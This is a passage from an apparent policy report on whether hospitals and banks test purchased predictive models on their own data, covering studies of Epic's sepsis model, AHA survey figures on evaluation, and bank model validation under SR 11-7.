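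Most of the patients the model caught did not need its alerts, because doctors gave them antibiotics in time anyway. Only 183 of the patients it flagged got antibiotics late, or one in every 38 patients with an alert. About 40% of the patients it missed, roughly 680 people, also got antibiotics late. The model therefore caught about one in five of the patients whom doctors were slow to treat.

### Epic's reply

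Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before launch. The company also said, in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients and that customers had "complete transparency" into the model.

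The threshold objection is weak. Michigan's own managers had chosen a threshold of six, which was within the range of five to eight that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have cut the false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of the cases and would have missed more. The AUROC would have stayed the same. The weights in this version of the model were also fixed, so a hospital could adjust when the alert fired but not how the model ranked patients.

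Epic had a stronger case on transparency. Its customers could look up the model's formula and accuracy figures, though those figures described other hospitals' patients. Secrecy alone therefore can't explain why customers didn't test the model.

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic and Michigan defined sepsis and its onset differently. He did not think Epic had miscalculated its figures. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Michigan used federal surveillance criteria, or diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of one another. In Singh's view, Epic had built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized, at the time they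 recognized it.

### How the timing changes the score

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The model's inputs include antibiotics, so the score rises at one o'clock. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at three. Measured against those criteria, the model gave two hours' warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis an hour before the score rose.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters. The study scored the same model three times on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, each time counting fewer of the model's predictions. It took orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs of treatment.

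| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

So the same model at the same hospital can look excellent, poor or no better than guessing, depending on which scores are counted. The 0.87 does not help a doctor, because it includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. The 0.47 is closest to what a hospital wants to know, because in 85% of the sepsis cases treatment began before the patient met the criteria.

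Judging Epic's model by its AUROC of 0.47 is a little unfair, because any model would do worse early in a stay, when there is less information. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used nothing clinicians had ordered, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's fell further, which suggests that its model was relying partly on doctors' suspicions.

### Nine hospitals, nine results

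Michigan's results may not have been typical. In 2023 Singh and researchers at two other universities published results from nine hospitals in one network, covering more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with higher rates of sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick.

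Patel and colleagues later obtained the figures for each hospital, which showed AUROCs ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. The pattern was much weaker at hospitals with rates in between. The AUROC was 0.60 at one with a sepsis rate of 6.5%, and 0.70 at another with a rate of 8.2%. A hospital couldn't have worked out from its sepsis rate alone how well the model would do there.

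This is why one hospital's test can't replace another's. The Michigan result was a good reason to doubt Epic's figures, and all nine hospitals did fall short of 0.76. (Patel and colleagues' average across all the studies they pooled was 0.65.) But six of the nine did better than Michigan's 0.63 and three did worse, so a hospital could not learn from Michigan's result whether its own model was mediocre or barely better than guessing.

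### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It used a large set of decision trees instead of the simple formula. It also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines suspected infection with signs of organ failure. Each hospital could retrain the new version on its own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model locally. The new version outperformed the old one at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's results roughly agree with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

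| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who get sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The model still performed differently from hospital to hospital after retraining. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its alerts were not the most likely to be correct, because sepsis was rarest there.

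The last row depends on which patients Wong and colleagues excluded. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable, so they left out anyone who developed sepsis in that window. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total.

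All four systems ran this test after launch. They couldn't run both versions silently, because staff already depended on sepsis alerts. Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts tested silently before deciding whether to launch. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) retrained the new version on about 250,000 of the hospital system's past encounters and checked it on 198,494 later ones (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses to judge hospitals, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under a federal surveillance definition.

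Those figures somewhat overstate how well the model performs. Two thirds of the encounters were emergency patients who went home, and they are easy to rank below people with failing organs. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first lactate test, although it stayed high when they used blood cultures or antibiotics as the cutoff instead. So the new version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than the old one did, but it may still depend on them to some extent.

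In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version silently at three Tufts hospitals near Boston, without retraining it. Most studies use each patient's highest score, and by that method the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. But nurses see alerts throughout a patient's stay. When the researchers checked hour by hour whether the score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

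Wong and colleagues recommend temporarily silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. At Tufts, silencing them for eight hours lowered the hourly AUROC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm can silence a later, correct alert. A hospital therefore has to test the alerts as its staff will receive them, including any silencing of repeats.

It is unclear how much local retraining helps. Tufts got 0.86 without it, within the range of the four systems that had retrained, and none of these studies compared retrained and unretrained versions on the same patients. Retraining also makes testing easier, because a hospital that retrains must match the model's inputs to its own records and identify its past sepsis cases, which is much of the work of a local evaluation.

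None of these studies shows whether the model helps patients live longer. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that the original version of the model may improve outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced the alert. But the study used billing codes to identify patients, and a hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care hasn't improved.

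### Why so few published tests?

The case fits the explanation that bundling discourages testing. The Michigan researchers attributed the model's spread to easy integration with the record software and loose federal regulation. The case also fits the explanation of misplaced trust, since hundreds of hospitals used the model for up to three years while the main evidence for it came from Epic.

Cost is a less convincing explanation here than elsewhere. Epic's software had already stored the scores, so the researchers only had to pull the data (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*, 2024). The researchers still needed people who could decide what counts as sepsis and find it in the records, and the published tests come mostly from large academic systems that have such people. In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (2021),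 an editorial on the Michigan study, Habib, Lin and Grant urged health systems to support data scientists for this work and worried that more complex models might be impossible for hospitals to check. That hasn't happened with the second version of Epic's model, because a test needs only the scores and the outcomes, however complex the model is.

Hospitals must also have cared about the harm a bad sepsis model could do. Federal agencies judge them on sepsis care, so more of that harm falls on the hospitals themselves than it would with most other models.

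The case can't show how many hospitals skipped the test, because some may have tested the model privately and published nothing.

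## What US hospitals report about testing their models

The only way to count the hospitals that test their models nationwide is to ask them. Most national figures on local evaluation in US hospitals come from the American Hospital Association's (AHA) yearly survey on information technology, which first asked about predictive models in 2023. The survey receives funding from ASTP, the technology policy office of the federal health department.

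### The survey and its questions

The AHA sends its survey to the chief executive of every US hospital, member or not, and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology complete it, usually the chief information officer. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,547 non-federal acute care hospitals (58%) responded in 2023 and 2,253 (51%) in 2024.

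Huang, Lyu and colleagues found in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025) that the hospitals that don't respond are more often small, rural and independent. To correct for this, analysts estimate each hospital's chance of responding from its size, ownership, region and a few other traits, and give more weight to answers from hospitals that are less likely to respond. If a hospital's estimated chance is 40%, its answer counts as 2.5 hospitals. If the chance is 80%, it counts as 1.25. Weighting can't correct for non-response if, among hospitals with the same traits, those that test their models are also more willing to answer questions about testing.

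The main question is what share of the hospital's predictive models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". Hospitals answer separately for accuracy, for bias and, since 2024, for evaluation or monitoring after launch, choosing from all, most, some, few, none and don't know.

That wording allows a hospital that belongs to a system to count a test on the whole system's data, even if nobody looked at its own patients separately. For example, the Yale New Haven hospital where Epic's deterioration score did worst could have counted the combined test of all seven hospitals. The answers also don't measure how much testing a hospital has done, since a hospital that has tested its only model will answer "all", while one that has tested 20 of its 50 models will answer "some".

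The question also doesn't distinguish between tests run before and after launch, so some hospitals that reported testing may have run their first test years after staff began using the model. A press release from the American Heart Association (2025) nevertheless presents the AHA survey's 61% figure as the share of hospitals using predictive tools that had validated them on local data "prior to deployment".

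### Why 61% and 80% can both be right

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analyzed the 2023 answers in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*. In the most widely seen version of the results, which Healthcare Dive also reported, 61% of the hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. The 61% counts only hospitals that had tested most or all of their models, so the other 39% may include hospitals that had tested fewer. Chang and colleagues also count the hospitals that had tested some or a few.

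| Share of hospitals that use predictive models | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Tested some or a few | 17% | 11% | 29% | 17% |
| Tested any | 80% | 82% | 73% | 74% |
| Don't know | not published | 15% | not published | 21% |

(Chang and colleagues get 63% where Nong and colleagues got 61%, probably because they used slightly different samples. Huang and colleagues got 62.6%.)

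The bottom two rows for 2024 add up to 97% for accuracy and 95% for bias, so only about 3% of hospitals said they had tested none of their models for accuracy, and about 5% said so for bias. These figures are hard to reconcile with the small number of published tests of Epic's sepsis model. Perhaps hospitals run many tests that they never publish. They may also count fairly modest checks as evaluation. The survey data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

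The "don't know" answers at the bottom of the table matter. When the person who knows most about a hospital's software can't say whether anyone has checked its models for bias, the test may have happened at the hospital system's headquarters, or not at all. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had built their models rose from 1% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Because the shares are similar, these may largely be the same hospitals that could not say whether anyone had tested their models.

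Chang and colleagues keep these answers in the denominator, which in effect counts those hospitals as not testing. Excluding them raises the share of hospitals that tested most or all models for accuracy in 2024 from 71% to 84% (71 ÷ 85), and the share for bias from 57% to 72%. Only 71% of hospitals used predictive models inside their EHR in 2024, so about 50% of all hospitals (71% of 71%) both used models and tested most or all of them for accuracy.

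*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) also analyzes the 2024 survey but reports lower rates of 66% for accuracy and 53% for bias. It covers 1,752 hospitals that use predictive models, including some whose models run outside the EHR, while Chang and colleagues cover 1,587. Ignoring the survey weights, 66% of 1,752 is about 1,150 hospitals and 71% of 1,587 is about 1,130, so the larger sample mostly adds hospitals that don't report testing.

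The 2024 survey can yield figures from 50% (most or all models, out of all hospitals) to 96% (any model, leaving out "don't know"). The most useful single figure is 71%, as long as it is reported with the 15% who didn't know. It may still be too high because some hospitals never responded. If those hospitals tested at the same 41% rate as the independent hospitals that did respond, the true figure would be about 56%.

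### Which hospitals test

The next table gives Chang and colleagues' figures for the share of hospitals that tested most or all of their models. Critical access hospitals are very small and usually far from any other hospital.

| | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 31% |
| Uses the leading EHR vendor | 69% | 80% | 64% |
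| Uses another EHR vendor | 53% | 52% | 45% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 61% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 64% | 75% | 61% |
| Under 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Urban | 65% | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 57% | 60% | 50% |
| Critical access | 59% | 59% | 47% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 83% |
| Nonprofit | 60% | 72% | 55% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 43% |

Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle to testing. Hospitals with 400 or more beds pay the least per patient for a test, but they test only nine percentage points more than the smallest hospitals and no more than those with 100 to 399 beds. Belonging to a system makes a far bigger difference, at 35 points.

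Expertise and shared costs could explain the 35-point gap, since a small hospital in a system doesn't have to hire its own data scientist or negotiate its own access to stored predictions. But some of the gap may arise because a hospital in a system can report the system's test as its own. The table also compares raw rates, which aren't adjusted for differences in wealth, location and software between hospitals in systems and independent ones.

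Money and skills seem to affect whether hospitals test their models. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with higher operating margins reported more testing, as did hospitals that built their own models instead of using ones from their EHR vendor (Fierce Healthcare, *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*). A hospital that has built a model already has the data and staff to test it, and probably had to test it to get it working. Among hospitals that used models in 2024, only 23% of independent hospitals had built any themselves, compared with 55% of those in health systems.

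These results don't settle whether trust in vendors stops hospitals from testing. Customers of Epic, the leading EHR vendor, report testing much more than other hospitals (80% against 52%), the opposite of what we would expect if trust in a well-known vendor reduced testing. But the survey question covers all of a hospital's models together. A hospital could test the three models it built, leave the one that came with its records system untested, and truthfully answer "most". Finding out whether bundled models get less testing would require asking about each model, or at least each source, separately.

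Lack of money can't fully explain the missing tests either. Even among hospitals with 400 beds or more, 26% did not report testing most of their models for accuracy, and 39% did not report testing most of them for bias. These figures include some "don't know" answers. The lower rate of bias testing fits the idea that hospitals look less hard for errors that mainly hurt particular groups of patients. But a bias test needs more cases, as well as reliable records of race and other traits, so cost could also explain the lower rate.

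For-profit hospitals report exactly the same rate of testing for bias as for accuracy, as they did in 2023, while in every other group in the table the rate for bias is 7 to 17 points lower. The most likely reason is that a few large chains each gave one answer for all their hospitals. Chang and colleagues say that decisions by whole systems explain part of the large shifts they saw in where hospitals get their models. If the same is true of testing, the answers from the 222 for-profit hospitals in the 2024 sample may reflect only a handful of decisions, and the survey's thousands of responses contain much less independent information than the same number of separate decisions would.

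About two thirds of the hospitals that use predictive models without reporting that they test most of them for accuracy belong to hospital systems. Help for independent hospitals may be useful, but it would not reach this group. Independent hospitals that use models are less likely to report testing most of them, but fewer independent hospitals use models at all. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive models, and 59% of these did not report testing most of them for accuracy, which is about 22% of all independent hospitals. Among hospitals in systems, 86% used models, and 24% of these did not report testing most of them, which is about 21% of all hospitals in systems. These two shares are similar, and roughly 69% of hospitals belong to systems, so most of the hospitals that don't report this testing are in systems.

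The survey also covers who is accountable for evaluating models. In 2024, 66% of hospitals named a special committee, 60% named department heads, and only 3% said nobody. Three quarters named more than one party, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues liken this to the layers of checking that banks use. Shared accountability could also mean that each party assumes another is doing the work. The survey doesn't cover whether a reviewer can stop a purchase, which the interviews with city employees suggested is what matters.

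### Did hospitals test more in 2024?

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that tested most or all of their models rose by 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias. The share that tested any model hardly changed. So, if the hospitals answered accurately, few started testing, but many that already tested some of their models began testing most of them.

The increase in accuracy testing came almost entirely from the groups of hospitals that already tested more. The share testing for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals in systems but fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. It rose 11 percentage points among Epic's customers and fell one point among customers of other vendors.

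It is unclear whether two federal rules that were in the news in 2024 caused the rise in testing. One covers the information that EHR vendors must give about their models, and the other covers discrimination by tools that guide patient care. The main duties under both took effect only after the survey closed in September 2024, though hospitals may have begun to prepare earlier. Because the rules covered the whole country at once, there is no similar group of hospitals without them for comparison. Independent hospitals faced the same rules but did not report more testing. They may have lacked the staff to react, but in that case staffing explains the pattern at least as well as the rules do.

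Another possible explanation is that the set of hospitals that answered changed between the two years. Huang and colleagues' sample has 2,562 hospitals but 4,055 yearly responses, so 1,493 hospitals answered in both years and 1,069 in only one. Weighting reduces the effect of such changes but can't remove it. An analysis of only the hospitals that answered twice would be much more convincing.

Hospitals also changed what they used the models for. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61%, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. A hospital can check within weeks whether a model predicted missed appointments correctly, because it is clear who turned up. If hospitals added many models that are easy to test, the proportion they had tested could rise even if they tested their sepsis and deterioration scores no more than before.

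### Do hospitals that test less adopt generative AI sooner?

In the 2024 survey, 31.5% of hospitals said they used generative AI inside their EHR, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Everson and colleagues compared these answers, from 2,174 hospitals, with what the hospitals said about testing their *predictive* models. They gave each hospital one point for testing most or all of its models for accuracy, one for bias and one for monitoring after launch.

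| Practices in place for most or all predictive models | Uses generative AI | Plans to within a year | Later, never or don't know | Users as a share of users and planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% | 59% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% | 78% |
| Two | 55% | 21% | 24% | 72% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |

Generative AI use was highest among hospitals with one evaluation practice in place and lower among those with more. Hospitals with none were the least likely to use it, and half of them had no plans to start soon. Everson and colleagues write that hospitals with less robust evaluation were more likely to be early adopters, but only the bottom three rows support this.

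Everson and colleagues suggest that the hospitals planning to adopt generative AI within a year fall into two groups. Some have little experience evaluating predictive models. Others evaluate and monitor all of their predictive models, and may be somewhat slower to adopt generative AI because they are more cautious. This is plausible, but nobody asked the hospitals why they were waiting.

For-profit hospitals probably account for some of the drop in the last row. They report the most testing, but only 6.5% of them used generative AI in 2024, and another 51% planned to within a year. If a few chains had scheduled their launch for 2025, the table would make them look cautious. Everson and colleagues adjusted for ownership, EHR vendor and other traits, and still found a difference among hospitals that were using generative AI or about to. Those with all three practices were 12 percentage points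 less likely to be using it already than those with one. The margin of error runs from 4.5 to 19.6 points, so the difference may be real, but its size is very uncertain.

The row for no practices also includes hospitals that tested only some of their models and hospitals where the person answering didn't know. About a third of hospitals that use predictive models are in this row, but Chang and colleagues' figures imply that only a few percent had tested nothing. The rows for one and two practices each contain about a tenth of the hospitals.

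Whether a hospital uses generative AI seems to depend more on its EHR vendor than on its testing habits. Of Epic's customers, 49% already used it, compared with 16% of Oracle's and 14% of Meditech's. Hospitals adopt these tools when their vendor offers them, as they did with the sepsis model. The 2024 survey covered testing only for predictive models, so it doesn't show whether early adopters of generative AI had tested it.

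*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports adoption figures for 2025, when 55% of hospitals responded. Use of generative AI inside the EHR rose from 31.5% of hospitals in 2024 to 61% in 2025, close to the roughly 56% that hospitals' own plans had pointed to. The paper puts overall use at 77%, more than double the 2024 rate, and describes this as far above what hospitals had planned, but the 77% includes tools outside the EHR, which the 2024 figure left out. The most common use was software that listens to a visit and drafts the notes, at 73% of hospitals.

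The same comparison appears to show that the share of hospitals using predictive AI inside the EHR fell from about 69% to 57%. So many hospitals probably didn't switch off their models within a year. The 2024 question counted apps launched from the EHR, while the 2025 questionnaire asked separately about tools inside and outside the EHR, so some hospitals may have counted the same tools as inside in 2024 and outside in 2025. If a change of wording can produce a 12-point drop, the way the survey was run could also explain part of an 8-point rise in testing between two other years.

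### What executives mean by "evaluate"

In a small 2026 survey, the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a large health system based in Pittsburgh, and the research firm KLAS interviewed 25 health system executives. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that 23 of them (92%) said their organizations evaluate AI tools from outside vendors before launch.

Some of the executives said they ran formal test cases with the vendor and required a manager to sign off. Others compared the tool's output with a person's, for instance by having both assign billing codes to the same records. Some tried the tool in a copy of their software that doesn't affect real patients, and others ran a limited pilot. Comparing billing codes on the hospital's own records is a local evaluation. A limited pilot may be one too, or it may only show whether staff like the tool. Test cases that the vendor helps to choose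 could miss the patients on whom the tool does badly.

Only 11 of the 25 said they had a data platform or other environment where they could test an outside vendor's tool. So at least 12 of the 23 who said they evaluate tools either had no such environment or did not know of one. Some said testing was hard when the AI was built into a vendor's platform, or when they couldn't easily run it on their own data.

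Twenty-five interviews are too few to estimate a national rate, and UPMC has an interest in the subject because it has built its own platform for validating outside vendors' models. Still, the executives' descriptions are more informative than the 92% figure. If executives use the word this loosely in an interview, the people who fill in the AHA's questionnaire may too. But the questionnaire specifies the hospital's own data and gives sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy, which should rule out pilots that only measure staff satisfaction.

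Surveys about governance are even less direct evidence of testing. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* describes a 2025 survey of health system finance chiefs in which 70% reported some kind of process for governing AI, up from 41% a year earlier. A committee that only reads vendors' materials would count as a process, even if no one tests the models.

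Nobody seems to have checked hospitals' answers to the AHA against their records. Huang and colleagues warn that respondents may misremember, interpret the terms differently or give the answer that sounds responsible, and they suggest comparing the survey with objective measures. A researcher could do this for a sample without much difficulty, by asking 50 hospitals that answered "all" to produce, for one model, the test date, number of patients, results and what the hospital did about them. The national figures would deserve a good deal of trust if 45 could do so, but if only ten could, the answers would mostly reflect what hospitals think they ought to say.

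In its 2025 questionnaire, the AHA (2025) asked hospitals for the first time what share of their generative AI tools they had tested for accuracy on their own data, giving the usefulness of the generated text as an example of accuracy. It also asked how many tools they had development and testing information for, and whether the people who use the tools could see that information. Richwine and colleagues do not report answers to these questions, so the 2024 rates are still the latest national figures on testing, and there are none yet for generative AI.

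The *2026 American Hospital Association Information Technology (IT) Survey* (2026) repeats the testing questions and adds some about particular tools. For example, hospitals report whether they routinely use an algorithm that detects sepsis early or one that flags bleeding on head scans. The answers should make it possible for the first time to count how many of the responding hospitals use a sepsis algorithm, but the survey has no question about whether they have tested that algorithm.

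## Banks: validation expected by supervisors

Since 2011, US banks have had written instructions to test the models they buy. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) on April 4 of that year. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017.

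*Model risk management* is the practice of listing, validating, monitoring and challenging the models a bank uses. Validation in banking is broader than local evaluation in this report, because it includes reviewing a model's design as well as testing its results. The OCC issued guidance on credit scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. In 2011, SR 11-7 extended the guidance to a model's whole life, from design to retirement.

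### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The two agencies defined a model as any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. This included credit and fraud scores, no matter who built them.

The agencies expected a bank that bought a model to first get evidence from the vendor about how the model worked, what data the vendor had used, what the vendor's tests had found and where the model might fail. They also expected each bank to validate its own use of the model and to keep checking performance "using the bank's own outcomes", which amounts to local evaluation.

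The guidance also covered who should validate models. Its central idea is *effective challenge*, meaning criticism by informed people who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. Validators should generally have no stake in whether the model passes, should understand both the mathematics and the business, and should have explicit authority to challenge the people who build and use models. If validation found faults too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. Few of the city employees who reviewed AI purchases had this kind of authority.

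Supervisors also expected every bank to keep an inventory of its models, listing each one's purpose, any limits on its use, the people responsible, and the dates of completed and planned validations. Banks were to review each model at least once a year, though the review could simply confirm that earlier validation was still good enough. Internal auditors, another separate group, were to check that validations happened on time.

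A community bank with a few simple models could do much less. It did not need its own model builders, and it could hire outsiders to validate its models as long as somebody inside the bank could understand the results. At least one of the cities that bought AI had nobody on staff who could understand such results.

### How examiners gave guidance force

Guidance is not legally binding, but examiners regularly review a bank's policies and records and can write up criticisms that management has to answer. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law.

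The inventory probably made it easier for examiners to check whether a bank had tested a credit model it bought, because they could look up the date of the model's last validation and ask for the report. Some hospitals, by contrast, couldn't say whether anyone had tested their models.

Banks responded by investing substantially in regular validation cycles, documentation standards and organizational structures, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) by Orrick, another law firm. The documentation standards and organizational structures could be little more than paperwork. Orrick also reports complaints that examiners had applied the guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

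### Validating a model whose code is secret

Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts whether a borrower will default within 12 months, and the vendor won't reveal the code. The steps below follow the 2011 guidance, but the numbers are invented.

The bank first reviews the *design evidence*, asking what data the vendor used and comparing the borrowers in that data with its own. A model built on credit card customers nationwide may poorly suit a bank that lends to farmers in one state. The vendor's documents should also show what the model does not cover.

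Since the bank can't read the model's code, it relies on *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing the inputs slightly and checking how much the score moves. If an applicant's predicted risk jumps from 3% to 9% when their debt rises by $100, the model may be unstable.

*Back-testing* compares a model's past predictions with what happened, over a period whose data did not go into building the model. Suppose a bank made 5,000 loans to which its model gave an average default risk of 3%, so it should expect about 150 defaults. If the model is right and borrowers default independently, the number would fall between about 126 and 174 in 19 cases out of 20. If the bank counts 190, it investigates because that is outside the range.

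The model may not be at fault. Borrowers don't default independently, because a factory closure or a recession hits many of them at once, so the true range is wider than the formula suggests. The range of default rates is also wider for small portfolios. A bank with only 200 such loans would expect six defaults and could see ten, a rate of 5%, without having statistical grounds to doubt the model.

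The agencies recommended early warning measures for models with long horizons. For this model, the bank could count the payments that borrowers miss in the first three months while it waits twelve months for the full back-test. The agencies did not accept early measures as a replacement for that test, nor did they accept a vendor's results on data the vendor had set aside during development. A vendor's accuracy figures often come from such data.

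A bank can find out sooner whether a fraud model is right, because customers take only weeks to dispute payments they didn't make. But disputes don't show whether a blocked payment was genuine, so the bank has to ask the customer.

In *benchmarking*, the bank runs the same applicants through another model, perhaps a rival vendor's, or compares the scores with credit bureau data. A large disagreement needs explaining but does not show which model is wrong. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two vendors may have trained on much the same data. The agencies warned banks not to take too much comfort from agreement.

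*Monitoring* means repeating these tests after launch and checking that the right data still reach the model. It would have helped the Toronto hospital whose images arrived in the wrong file format.

Banks are also supposed to track *overrides*, cases in which staff overrule the model. Suppose loan officers approved 300 applicants whom the model would have turned down, with an average predicted default risk of 12%. The model predicts 36 defaults, but only 12 happen. Either the officers are good at spotting safe borrowers, or the model overestimates the risk of applicants like these. Under the 2011 guidance, overrides that consistently improve on the model are often a sign that it needs rebuilding.

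Overrides are especially useful because a back-test covers only the loans a bank made. The bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so a model could turn away thousands of good customers and still pass. Loans that officers approved against the model's recommendation are one of the few sources of evidence about the people it would reject. That evidence is imperfect because the officers chose the applicants who looked best.

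The bank can do all this with stored scores and outcomes, as a hospital can with Epic's sepsis model. Outcomes are easier for the bank to establish, because it already records every missed payment in order to collect its money, while a hospital has to decide what counts as sepsis.

### What surveys of financial firms measure

No survey of banks seems to measure what share of their models they have tested on their own data, so there is no banking figure to compare with the 71% of hospitals that reported testing most or all of their models for accuracy. There also don't seem to be public figures on how many bought models banks have validated, how many validators they employ or how long the backlog is, though some may be available to the industry, for instance in Risk.net's series *Model Risk Benchmarking 2026*.

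The closest figures come from Britain, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, have surveyed firms about AI four times. In the third survey, Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms used AI. The sample was 118 firms in banking, insurance and investment, according to Quinn's *Bank of England Survey Finds 75% of FS Firms Now Use AI*. The fourth survey, published on October 26, 2026, put adoption at 86%, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

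The main figures on bought systems come from Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. A "high-materiality" system is one the firm itself rates as highly important.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI systems that come from third parties | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Same, among high-materiality systems | not given | 35% | 53% |
| Share of all AI systems that firms rate high-materiality | not given | 16% | 7% |

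The number of high-materiality systems rose, even though the last row shows their share falling from 16% to 7%. The total number of systems must therefore have more than doubled. Firms have added many minor systems, and more of the important ones now come from outside the firm.

Only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built. Wraight reports that 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Some firms must have given both answers, since 24% and 81% add up to more than 100%, though Wraight writes that firms relied on vendors "instead". The most common difficulty in governing AI, picked by 54%, was applying model risk management to vendors' models.

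These answers are weak evidence of how many firms test their models. A firm can test a model thoroughly on its own customers without knowing how it works inside, as the back-test above shows, or study the vendor's documents closely and never run a test. Still, if four in five firms rely on what the vendor tells them, they probably aren't all testing the models carefully.

Ten firms account for 43% of all the systems in the survey, so a few large buyers could have changed the 53% figure a lot. The figures on knowledge count firms rather than systems, so a small insurer counts as much as a big bank. UK supervisors have had model risk principles for banks since 2023, and wrote them partly with AI in mind (Financial Institutions News' *BoE and PRA respond on AI in financial services*). The survey also covers insurers and investment firms, so it can't show whether those principles made banks any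 better at this than the other firms.

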